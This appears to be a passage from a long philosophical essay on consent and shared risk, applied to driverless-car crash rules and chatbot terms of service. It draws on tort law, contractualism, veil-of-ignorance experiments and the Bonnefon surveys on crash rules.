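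Enoch thinks the doctor may treat an unconscious man who would have refused only because needles terrify him. But this man and the first patient would both have refused, so asking whether they would have consented doesn't distinguish them. Asking what they would want if they were rational doesn't help either, since perfect rationality might remove both the faith and the phobia. Later gratitude is also no guide. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is perfectly happy afterwards to have had the transfusion, and still thinks her case is more troubling than the man's.

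Enoch explains the difference by the depth of the commitment. The believer wants to have her belief and wants it to govern what she does, so treating her goes against something close to the centre of who she is. The anxious man has a fear he would happily lose, and treating him frustrates a desire he doesn't identify with. The main obstacle to treating him was that someone would have had to hold him down, which was no longer necessary once he passed out.

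The tort scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, accepts that this has some moral force but thinks the law should ignore it. If the anxious man had signed a form clearly refusing any transfusion, Simons thinks a doctor who gave him one anyway should be liable for battery, just as if the refusal had been religious.

For institutions, Simons seems right. Someone has to decide which refusals are deep, and the hospital or company that wants to proceed is a poor judge. Enoch accepts that people may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' commitments. People would have at least as much reason to distrust a chatbot company that sorted its users' objections to police reports into principled and nervous ones.

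### The salt and the borrowed book

People want consent to protect more than their deep commitments. Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. If she still refuses after he explains that he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway, she wrongs him. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but he should have the final say over his own dinner.

Enoch concludes that the value people call autonomy contains two concerns. Nonalienation means that others do not treat a person against the commitments that person identifies with. Sovereignty means that the decision is the person's own to make. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy nonalienation, because a doctor can respect an unconscious patient's commitments by acting on what she would have said. It cannot satisfy sovereignty, because what someone would have decided in other circumstances is no substitute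 for letting them decide.

Enoch illustrates the difference with an example he credits to the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague is away, and you want a book from his office. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. You can be right that he would say yes and still wrong him by taking the book, because what he minds is being left out of the decision.

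The same holds on a larger scale. Enoch imagines a dictator whose policies fit everyone's deep commitments. This counts in the policies' favour, but the country is still a dictatorship because its people have no say. In a later article, *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch argues that even a single policy that fits a person's commitments may infringe their sovereignty if the state enforces it without their actual consent.

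### When the maker guesses right

Suppose a carmaker gives everyone's risk equal weight without telling anyone, believes its buyers would approve, and is right about 95% of them. If it sells 200,000 cars, 190,000 buyers have a car whose rule they would have accepted, and the company has probably not alienated them. The other 10,000 may include parents who deeply believe that they must protect their own children first, and the company has unknowingly acted against that belief. It has also taken the decision away from all 200,000 buyers, including the satisfied majority, who are in the same position as the colleague with the book.

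American tort law, as Simons describes it, is similarly cautious about relying on a correct guess that someone would consent. Simons calls actual consent the "gold standard" and thinks people should rely on presumed consent only when they are justified in acting without asking. A camper may cover a shivering friend who has fallen asleep, and a stranger in a cinema may tap someone on the shoulder to ask them to turn off a phone. But if a reliable prediction were always enough, a doctor could treat each patient as the typical patient would want, without asking.

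The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, set stricter conditions. The evidence that the person would agree must be overwhelming, there must be no time to ask, and the act must prevent a serious loss to that same person. A driverless car has no time to ask its passenger in the second before a crash, but its maker had plenty of time to ask before the sale. A rule that protects pedestrians at the passenger's expense also fails the last condition, because it does not save the passenger from a loss. A chatbot company can hardly ask a user's permission when it reports him for planning an attack, but it can explain when he signs up that it makes such reports.

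One of Simons's invented cases closely resembles undisclosed design. A fairground sells a ride through a dark tunnel in which scary creatures lurch at the customers. If it describes the ride honestly, a customer who comes out upset has no claim. If it advertises a gentle trip down a river and delivers the same ride, Simons thinks it should be liable, even though some customers would enjoy the fright more if they didn't expect it. The fairground could have told people and let those who would hate the ride stay off it.

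But sovereignty protects only decisions that belong to the person, and a crash rule belongs only partly to the buyer. Buyers have a strong claim to know about and have a say in the extra risk they take for other people's sake, but no comparable claim to decide how much risk pedestrians take for theirs. Similarly, a chatbot user has a claim to know who may read a conversation, but it would be strange to give him the final say on whether anyone warns the person he has threatened.

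A refusal may still count even if it is selfish. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to a political authority, the refusal may have no effect, but he hesitates to extend this view to intrusions on a person or their property. Suppose your dog has settled in a neighbour's yard, and the neighbour refuses to let you in out of spite. The refusal is wrong, but as long as the dog is safe and will soon leave, you may still have to stay out. A carmaker that considers its reluctant buyers selfish therefore needs a further argument to justify ignoring their refusal.

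### Does clicking "I agree" count?

Online services can reply that they did ask, and that every user clicked "I agree". Dworkin's objection does not apply to a click, because it actually happened. But it is hard to work out what the person agreed to. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, calls this the question of scope, meaning which acts a given consent permits.

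Few people know what they are agreeing to when they click "agree". *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of American adults said they frequently do so without reading privacy policies, and another 22 per cent said they sometimes do. The habit is slightly embarrassing to admit, so the true figures may be higher. It is also hard to blame on laziness, because reading the terms and policies of every app a person uses would take hundreds of hours a year, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) adds that privacy policies have grown longer and harder to read over the past two decades, and that users probably don't read the updates either.

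Presenting terms more clearly does not ensure that people understand them. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app, and showed each of them its privacy policy in one of six designs. The parents had to scroll to the end, and then answered six questions about the important terms without being able to look back. They needed at least five right answers to pass. The most successful design repeated the main terms in short slides after the full text. With it, 41.7 per cent passed at the first attempt, which was not a statistically significant improvement on plain text.

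In three of the designs, parents could agree whatever their quiz score, and 97.3 per cent of those who failed did. The software showed these parents the correct answers after the quiz, so some may have learned the terms at the last moment and found them acceptable. No real child's data was at stake either. Still, because so few parents refused after failing, their agreement is very poor evidence that they had understood the policy.

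In the other three designs, parents who failed had to go through the material again and retake the quiz, and could not agree until they passed. Of these parents, 66.4 per cent improved their score. Ma and colleagues present this as a step towards "demonstrably informed consent", which requires a company to be able to show that a person both understood the important terms and agreed to them. As they read it, European data protection law requires companies to prove that a person consented, but not that the person understood specific terms.

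Even people who read a chatbot's terms carefully cannot give informed consent to a trade-off that the terms do not describe. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, analysed the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. None clearly described what the service does, and all allowed the provider to change the service without notice. When the terms themselves changed, users had 30 days to accept or leave. OpenAI's terms also stated that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", so agreeing to the terms did not mean agreeing to the policy.

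Under the tort doctrine of apparent consent, a person is not liable if they reasonably believe that someone has consented. Simons illustrates this with a case based on *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, decided in Massachusetts in 1891. A ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, but then joins the line and holds out her arm, and the nurse who vaccinates her is not liable. A company might argue that it is likewise entitled to treat a click as consent. But the nurse has explained the procedure and has no reason for doubt. A company that knows most of its users do not read its terms can reasonably believe that they want the service, but not that they have accepted a particular trade-off deep in the text.

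Courts may enforce the terms anyway. Simons notes that contract law has good reason to go by what the parties publicly agreed, whatever they privately thought, because people must be able to rely on agreements. A click can therefore bind a user legally without showing that the user accepts the trade-off. If the user's only alternative is to give up a service they depend on, even a fully informed click may be closer to the choice of Dworkin's player, who gives in to avoid missing the game.

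Mill's discussion of poisons suggests a better method than longer terms. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on a poisonous drug without restricting anyone's freedom, because no buyer could wish not to know it was poisonous. This is the most harmless form of hypothetical consent, since it justifies only telling people something. A carmaker could state its crash rule in two sentences at the point of sale, and a chatbot company could do the same with its rule on police reports, without having to test customers on the rest of the terms.

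### Agreeing on someone else's behalf

Even if every buyer of a driverless car read those two sentences, understood them and freely agreed, the pedestrians would not have agreed to anything. A person who consents waives a claim of their own. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo gives the example of a man who lends his car to someone hurrying to the airport. The man gives up his own right that the borrower not take it, but taking it may still be wrong because his family will be without a car for days. Mill drew the same line for agreements. He held that people may agree as they like on matters that concern only themselves, but that an agreement does not bind them if it violates the rights of third parties.

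A 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* allows for "substitute" consent, in which someone with legal authority consents for a person who lacks the capacity to do so. A parent can agree to a child's operation, for example. A car owner has no such authority over an adult crossing the road, or over a friend in the back seat who never saw the terms.

A chatbot user cannot consent on behalf of the people they mention, whether the company promises confidentiality or lets staff read conversations. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to hurt his former partner. Even if the company had promised him complete confidentiality and he had accepted, her claim to a warning would be just as strong. Now suppose a woman asks the chatbot how to support a friend who has a serious illness. She may have agreed that staff can read flagged conversations, but her friend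 has not agreed to let them read about the illness.

Simons discusses an example that bears on whether pedestrians consent to traffic simply by going outdoors. Tony, a bus passenger, shouts that nobody may touch him, and another passenger, Ben, brushes against him while squeezing past. Ben is not liable. Some courts would explain this by saying that the law implies Tony's consent, but the American Law Institute's draft advises against that explanation because a person who is loudly objecting has not consented in any genuine sense. A better explanation is that the contact is minor and clearly justified by the needs of people sharing a bus.

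Pedestrians, like Tony, never agreed. A carmaker may expose them to some risk only if the risk is small enough, and the reasons for it good enough, to justify it to them anyway. Because a crash can kill, unlike a brush on a bus, the carmaker needs much stronger reasons than Ben did.

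## Accepting a risk before knowing who will bear it

A carmaker can't get every pedestrian's consent, but it can give pedestrians a reason to accept a rule that cars minimise deaths. It can argue that if all cars follow the rule, everyone's chance of dying on the road goes down, and that everybody can welcome the rule today because nobody yet knows who will be in a crash. Someone who reasons this way judges the rule ex ante, by the chances it gives each person beforehand. Judging it ex post means looking at what happened to each person in the end, including the passenger who died because her car followed the rule.

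*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* uses ex ante reasoning to defend the introduction of driverless cars as a whole. It argues that a safety feature is in a person's interest if it improves their chances, whether or not they later have an accident. Suppose a friend correctly tells a man travelling from Egypt to South Africa that flying is much safer than going by boat. The advice was good even if his plane crashes while a colleague has a pleasant voyage. The paper therefore rejects a possible comparison with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one.

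The traveller can improve his own odds by choosing the plane. With a crash rule, a person's odds also depend on what everyone else's car does, which makes it harder to say what is in that person's interest.

### A million people who ride and walk

Suppose a million people each own a driverless car and ride in it alone. They all ride the same amount and walk the same amount. In 100 unavoidable crashes each year, a car must either hit and kill three pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The numbers are invented and far higher than real ones.

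If every car protects its passenger, 300 pedestrians die each year, and each person's yearly risk of death is 300 in a million, or 3 in 10,000. If every car minimises deaths, 100 passengers die, and each person's risk is 1 in 10,000. Everyone's risk is lower under the second rule, so even a completely selfish person has reason to accept it for all cars.

Now suppose one owner, Ana, chooses the rule for her own car only. Her car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in one of the 100 conflicts. In a conflict, she dies if her car minimises deaths and lives if it protects her. Her risk as a pedestrian depends entirely on other people's cars.

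| Ana's yearly risk of death, per 10,000 | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 4 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 3 |

Ana lowers her own yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 if she chooses the protective car, whatever the other owners do. The same is true of every owner, but if they all choose it, each faces a risk of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. Ana's switch adds three times as much risk to other people as it removes from her, but that risk is spread over almost a million people, so each one's yearly risk rises by about 3 in 10 billion, which nobody would notice.

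So Ana can vote for a law that makes all cars minimise deaths and, if it doesn't pass, buy a car that protects her. She compares 1 with 3 when voting, but when buying she compares 3 with 4, or 0 with 1 if most other owners have already chosen cars that minimise deaths. Her choices are consistent, and neither shows her "real" opinion of the rule. Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar gap between the cars people approved of and the ones they would buy.

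Ana's purchase is consistent but still unfair. If everyone else's car minimises deaths, she benefits from the risk the others accept, while her protective car spares her from accepting it too. The question "Would you accept this rule?" is incomplete because Ana can consistently give different answers depending on whether the rule will bind everybody or only her.

### People who only ride or only walk

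The argument for the death-minimising rule has so far depended on the million people all being alike. Suppose one of them never rides and another never walks near traffic. The first faces a risk of 3 in 10,000 if cars protect passengers and none if they minimise deaths. The second faces no risk if cars protect passengers and a risk of 1 in 10,000 if they minimise deaths. Both can understand the rules perfectly and still prefer different ones, so more disclosure won't bring them to agree.

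Most people fall between these two. If someone walks *w* times as much as the average person and rides *r* times as much, their yearly risk per 10,000 is roughly 3*w* when cars protect passengers and *r* when they minimise deaths. Minimising deaths is better for anyone whose 3*w* is greater than *r*. A person who rides an average amount benefits if they walk more than a third as much as average. But a commuter who rides twice as much as average and walks half as much has a risk of 1.5 when cars protect passengers and 2 when they minimise deaths. A carmaker that told all its customers that minimising deaths lowers their risk would be wrong about that commuter.

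People therefore won't all accept a rule in advance if even a few of them differ enough in how they travel. Philosophers have responded either by imagining that people don't know how they differ, or by no longer requiring unanimity and asking instead who has the strongest objection to the rule.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both took the first course. Harsanyi imagined a person who has an equal chance of being anyone the rule affects and who chooses whatever gives the best expected result. With equal chances, the expected result is simply the average over everybody:

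expected result = (result for person 1 + … + result for person n) ÷ n

A selfish person in this position would pick the same rule as a utilitarian who wants to raise average welfare. If Ana were equally likely to be the person who never rides or the one who never walks, her expected risk would be 1.5 in 10,000 under passenger protection and 0.5 in 10,000 under the death-minimising rule.

Rawls's veil of ignorance also hides the odds of ending up in each position, so the people behind it can't work out an average. Rawls thought they should choose the option whose worst position is best, a strategy called maximin. For the two people just described, the worst risk is 3 under passenger protection and 1 under the other rule, so Rawls's method and Harsanyi's give the same answer.

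*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) presents a case in which the methods give different answers. A driverless car with one passenger can't brake in time for three pedestrians, who are crossing because a traffic light has failed. The car can make one of three manoeuvres, with the chances of survival shown below. The last column adds up each row to give the expected number of survivors.

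| Rule | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Minimise deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

Harsanyi's chooser minimises deaths, because that option gives someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people a 74.5 per cent chance of survival. Rawls's maximin strategy leads to the last row, where the worst-placed person has a 38 per cent chance instead of 1 per cent. Bruno and colleagues say the expected value of this option is just below that of minimising deaths, but by their own figures it is much closer to that of protecting the passenger. Someone who chooses maximin here accepts almost one more death, on average, so that nobody faces near-certain death.

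Rawls might not have recommended that, because he designed the veil for choosing the basic principles of a society, and a crash rule is much narrower. The result also depends on what counts as a position. If a position means a person's risk over the year, the worst one in the million-person example is a small risk of death, and maximin can be used to compare the rules by that risk. If it means how the person's year actually turned out, somebody is dead under either rule, so maximin favors neither.

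Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies to both veils. The person who never walks knows that she never walks, and she would have accepted the rule only if she hadn't known.

### Whose objection is strongest?

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) presents a theory in which people still know who they are. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* summarises it as the view that an action is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Theories of this kind are called contractualist. Each person may object to a rule on their own behalf, and whether the rule stands depends on how that objection compares with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Small objections from many people don't add up to a large one, so a million people who each want their parcel an hour earlier can't outweigh one person who would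 die as a result of the faster delivery.

The word "reasonably" means that nobody can veto a rule just by refusing it. The person who never walks would prefer passenger protection, but her refusal is reasonable only if her objection to the death-minimising rule is at least as strong as others' objections to passenger protection.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends ex ante contractualism, which compares people's objections to each rule based on how it affects their prospects. The person who never walks can object that the death-minimising rule adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, while the person who never rides can object that the alternative adds a risk of 3 in 10,000. The second objection is stronger, so the death-minimising rule passes even though the person who never walks would vote against it. This example shows how a theory can "count the numbers without aggregating", in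 the words of the article's subtitle. Having three pedestrians in each conflict instead of one triples each pedestrian's risk, so the larger number of deaths strengthens each pedestrian's own objection.

When people are all alike, as in the original million, each person's prospects are the average, and Frick's view agrees with Harsanyi's. The two views disagree when a few people carry most of the risk. Suppose 10,000 people do all the riding and the other 990,000 only walk, with the same 100 conflicts a year. If cars minimise deaths, 100 riders die each year, so each rider's yearly risk is 1 in 100. If cars protect passengers, 300 walkers die each year, but each walker's risk is only about 3 in 10,000. The riders have by far the strongest individual objection, so ex ante contractualism favours protecting them even though 200 more people die each year, while Harsanyi's chooser would minimise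 deaths.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox" points to a similar conflict in public health, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism matches people's intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to reconcile it with all of them. The case of the 10,000 riders looks like one of the difficult ones, because it is hard to accept 200 extra deaths a year and also hard to tell a small group that one in every hundred of them will die each year for the benefit of people who each face hardly any danger.

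### The passenger who dies

Suppose the law makes all cars minimise deaths, and one evening Ana's car swerves to spare three pedestrians and kills her. The carmaker tells her brother that the rule had cut her yearly risk of death by two-thirds. That is true, but Ana lost her whole life, and her brother may feel that the company is responding as if she had lost one ten-thousandth of it. The ex post objection to ex ante reasoning is that a person's complaint should match what the person suffered, so it can't be met by citing a favourable average.

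The carmaker can reply that Ana was not simply sacrificed for others, because for years she had walked among cars that would have swerved for her. This is a good reply to someone who both rides and walks, but the carmaker can't give it to the family of a passenger who never walked, because the rule only ever made that passenger less safe.

A more general reply is that ex post objections would rule out too many acceptable policies. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they find it difficult to justify the risks that most public policy creates. A city that lets vans deliver parcels can be sure that a van will eventually kill someone, and no individual's convenience outweighs that death, so the city would have to ban vans. If contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice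 differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses. The case of the 10,000 riders shows that contractualism can still differ from cost-benefit analysis, though only when the risks are unequal.

Ex post reasoning also has trouble with Ana's case. Her brother can point to a death, but under passenger protection the families of three pedestrians could have done the same. If objections can't be added together, the comparison is between one death and one death, which is a tie. Scanlon tried to break such ties by arguing that a rule that ignores the additional people gives their lives no weight. Philosophers disagree about whether he can do this without adding lives together.

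Looking only at prospects also causes problems. Suikkanen mentions that ex ante views can lead to objectionable rules. Suppose doctors could save thousands of lives by holding a lottery and performing a lethal experiment on the people whose names they drew. Everyone's chance of survival might improve, yet almost nobody thinks the doctors may do it. Ex ante contractualists can answer by judging each step separately. Performing the experiment is a further act after the draw, and by then the person chosen faces certain death and can object.

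This answer may defend the theory against the lottery case but still make crash rules hard to justify. When Ana's car begins to swerve, she is as identifiable as the person whose name the doctors drew. If the swerve is a new act, her objection is as strong as that person's. If it is only the delayed effect of a decision made a year earlier, she can object only to a small risk. The second description seems more natural when nobody makes a choice at the time of the crash, but it would be much less natural if an employee in a control room had to approve the manoeuvre.

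Suikkanen's other complaint is that ex ante views give moral importance to knowing who will be harmed, which should be irrelevant. Suppose a policy will certainly kill one person in a million, and the name is in a sealed file. While the file stays closed, everyone has a tiny objection. Once a clerk opens it, one person has an enormous objection, although the policy and its results are the same. Carmakers don't have such a file, but they can infer from their data that a nurse who drives home past the bars at closing time is more likely than most people to encounter someone stumbling into the road. The better a company can predict who will be in the conflicts, the less it can rely on everyone having the same small risk, which gives it an awkward incentive not to find out.

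Many people would add that society at least owes the victims something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain this. If Ana could object only to a small risk, and the rule's benefits were enough to justify that risk beforehand, her death gives her family no further claim. An ex ante contractualist could reply that people would agree in advance to compensation, as a kind of insurance. Paying £1 million for each of the 100 deaths would cost each of the million people £100 a year. But someone with no dependants may see little point in insurance that pays out only after they die. The reply also makes compensation depend on whether people want the insurance, whereas the families think they have a right to it.

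Suikkanen proposes a compromise called "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism, which counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. It would count in full Ana's death, the deaths of the pedestrians whom cars would kill under passenger protection, and the higher risk everyone else would then live with. This is closer to how people talk about road safety, where a town's good record doesn't end a bereaved family's complaint. The carmaker could admit that Ana's brother has lost something the average leaves out, though this view doesn't give the brother a reason to be satisfied.

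### Experiments behind the veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested a version of Harsanyi's method. In one case, a driverless car could hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Participants first imagined that they had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the pedestrians, and said what they would want the car to do. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, without the odds. People who had done this exercise were more likely to favour saving the larger number. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real donation to either a more effective or a less effective charity.

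The exercise makes people calculate and imagine several points of view, and either might have changed their answers. In an experiment with 735 participants, the comparison group therefore did the same exercise with the odds reversed, giving them a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The group with fair odds still gave more death-minimising answers afterwards. This suggests that arithmetic alone didn't cause the difference, but the difference could come from the fair odds moving people towards saving the nine, the reversed odds moving people away from it, or both.

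Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that Huang and colleagues told participants to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective", and that the death-minimising option was also safer for them. Participants behind this veil had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 9 in 10 chance if it didn't, so they may simply have been protecting themselves. Martin and colleagues instead gave people even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian, so their chance of dying was 50 per cent under either rule. Participants still favoured cars that minimise deaths, and were more willing to buy and ride in them than people who had imagined only the passenger's position.

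This is good evidence that concern for the larger number doesn't come only from self-protection. But the method is an odd veil of ignorance because it treats the two roles equally, even when they contain different numbers of people. In a crash with one passenger and nine pedestrians, someone equally likely to be in either role has a 1 in 2 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 18 chance of being any particular pedestrian, so the passenger gets nine times the weight of each pedestrian. Harsanyi also wouldn't have been troubled by the charge of selfishness, since he set out to show what selfish people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

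Greene, Huang and Bazerman go further in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* and argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. This seems too strong. Participants who learn that they have an equal chance of being each person, and who answer selfishly, are already following Harsanyi's procedure, which leads to the greatest average benefit almost by definition. And someone who must choose between nine deaths and one cannot express a preference for dividing the risk more equally.

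Bruno and colleagues gave people that third choice, using the survival chances in the table above. Their first study took 239 Italian participants through three stages in a fixed order. Behind the "thick" veil, modelled on Rawls, participants saw the survival chances without knowing which belonged to the passenger. Behind the "thin" veil, modelled on Harsanyi, they saw the roles but not which one was theirs. At the last stage, they learned their own role, which was either the passenger or one of the two pedestrians directly in the car's path.

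| Choice in the first study | Thick veil | Thin veil | As passenger | As pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 63.6% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 72.3% |
| Maximin | 32.6% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 22.7% |
| Protect the passenger | 3.8% | 6.2% | 28.3% | 5.0% |

Bruno and colleagues predicted more maximin choices behind Rawls's veil than behind Harsanyi's, but found the opposite. Their thick veil differed slightly from Rawls's, however, because participants knew they had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. A second study, with 76 people and the stages in random order, found no significant difference between the veils. This time, maximin was the most common choice behind both, at 50.7 and 57.0 per cent. The sample was small, but the change is large enough to suggest that the 63.6 per cent in the first study may be unreliable. A striking number of people chose maximin even though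 it added almost one expected death.

Knowing their role had a more consistent effect on people's choices. In the second study, participants who knew their role were always pedestrians, but in half of these cases the manoeuvre that minimised deaths would almost certainly kill them. Only about a quarter chose it then, compared with 64.5 per cent when it would save them, so people were protecting themselves, not just siding with pedestrians. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* also reports that perspective strongly determines which action people prefer.

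In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied the question with a tree-harvesting game instead of crashes. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four, in which some fields had far more trees than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the worst-off members of the group or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others didn't. The researchers promised participants a larger bonus, up to £1.50, for a larger harvest.

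In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the group that knew their fields, though with only 209 people in the analysis, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. In two much larger studies, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect also appeared when Weidinger and colleagues told participants that the rest of their group were bots, with odds 4.5 times as high. It disappeared in the fifth study, which charted the results of each principle but labelled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B". A veil may therefore do little unless people are also told what the rule is for, which matters to anyone planning to publish a set of weights.

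After the round, Weidinger and colleagues told each participant their new, randomly assigned field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, people who stood to lose by their original choice were more likely to repeat it if they had made it behind the veil, but only if they had chosen to help the worst-off. Among those people, 66 per cent repeated their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose, the corresponding figures were 29 and 33 per cent.

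This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing advance acceptance, because it measures whether people stand by a rule after learning that it will cost them something. The cost was part of a bonus in a round that never took place. Weidinger and colleagues also found that people who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were much more likely to have chosen to help the worst-off, and that attitudes to risk predicted very little. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and fairness is an easy reason to give for helping the disadvantaged.

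Huang and colleagues found that people reasoning behind a veil of ignorance favour the greatest total benefit, while Weidinger and colleagues found that they favour the worst-off. The results are compatible, because saving more people was the only impartial choice in the first experiment, while in the second the option with the largest total benefited those who were already ahead. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment that may explain why people don't settle on a single principle. Researchers prompted some participants to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. These participants behaved less selfishly, but their judgments moved further apart, each towards the ideal of fairness they already held. A wish to conform with their peers didn't reduce the division. Two people who have both set aside their own safety may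 still disagree about whether a car should save three pedestrians or give all four people a chance.

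## The same person as citizen and as buyer: surveys on crash rules

Someone buying a car knows they will be in it, which people behind a veil of ignorance have to pretend not to know. In six online surveys between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues asked people what a driverless car should do in a crash and which car they would want for themselves. Much of the later research on crash rules tries to repeat, explain or correct these surveys.

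The participants lived in the United States and took the surveys through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for 25 cents each. They read about a car that was about to hit one or more pedestrians and could spare them only by killing somebody else, usually its own passenger. The scenarios contained no probabilities, so anyone the car hit was certain to die. As Martin, Kusev and van Schaik later pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicles*, participants saw the crash only from the passenger's perspective and were not reminded that car owners are also pedestrians.

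### Six surveys

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They then placed the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Only 67 per cent expected cars to work that way in practice.

The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23 per cent. It rose with the number of lives saved, to roughly the level of the first survey. So these respondents thought that a larger number of lives should outweigh a smaller one, not that a passenger should give way to any pedestrian.

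The third survey was the first to ask about buying. Its 259 participants imagined riding in the car, some of them with a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated sacrificing the passengers to minimise deaths above the midpoint of the morality scale. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each car, the median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. A median of 50 on this scale means that the typical respondent was undecided even about the car that would save their family, not that half the participants would buy it.

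In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among three ways of programming a car, which would make it swerve, stay on course or pick at random. They did this separately for how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own. Bonnefon and colleagues called this the classic sign of a social dilemma. It is a mild one, though, because someone with no preference among the three programs would also give each about 33 points.

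The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth, 376 people rated the morality of self-sacrifice at a median of 70, about the same whether a human or a computer was driving. Their average agreement with enforcing it by law was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 59 if the government did not regulate its crash rule, and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by keeping people in ordinary cars for longer. They also wrote that people gave these answers at the very beginning of a public debate and that the attitudes might not last. In a later survey in Britain and Japan, however, people were again less willing to buy a car with a mandatory crash rule.

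The respondents' opposition to a law is harder to explain than their reluctance to buy. Ana, in the example of the million riders and walkers, bought a protective car but voted out of self-interest for a law that made everybody's car minimise deaths. These respondents approved of the death-minimising rule and wanted other people's cars to follow it, yet most did not want the law to impose it. Ana's kind of self-interest can't explain that. Perhaps they saw the danger the law would put them in as passengers but overlooked how it would protect them as pedestrians, a benefit the scenarios never mentioned. Or perhaps they thought that a government shouldn't order anyone's death, even to save more lives. The fifth survey gives some support to the second explanation, since people were even less willing to enforce the sacrifice on human drivers than on computers.

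### Consumers and citizens

The idea that one person can hold two sets of preferences is older than driverless cars. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), a book about environmental policy, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people consider what they want for themselves when they act as consumers, and what their community ought to do when they act as citizens. If Sagoff is right, we can't tell what people think the law should be from what they buy.

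Alphonce, Alfnes and Sharma (2013) mention that in 2008 Californians voted overwhelmingly to forbid battery eggs, which were then the most popular eggs in the state. A person can sincerely want such a ban and still not buy the more expensive eggs. A shopper who pays extra for one carton changes almost nothing for the hens, while a voter can help to change every carton at once and knows that everyone else will pay too. The Californians went further than the people in the car surveys by voting for the law.

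When transport planners consider a new road or a lower speed limit, they usually put a money value on each hour of travel time and each death avoided. Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, explain that economists mostly get these values by asking people to choose between imaginary routes, some quicker and some with fewer fatal accidents. Critics object that someone choosing a route answers as a consumer, and that the same person might want the government to balance time and safety differently.

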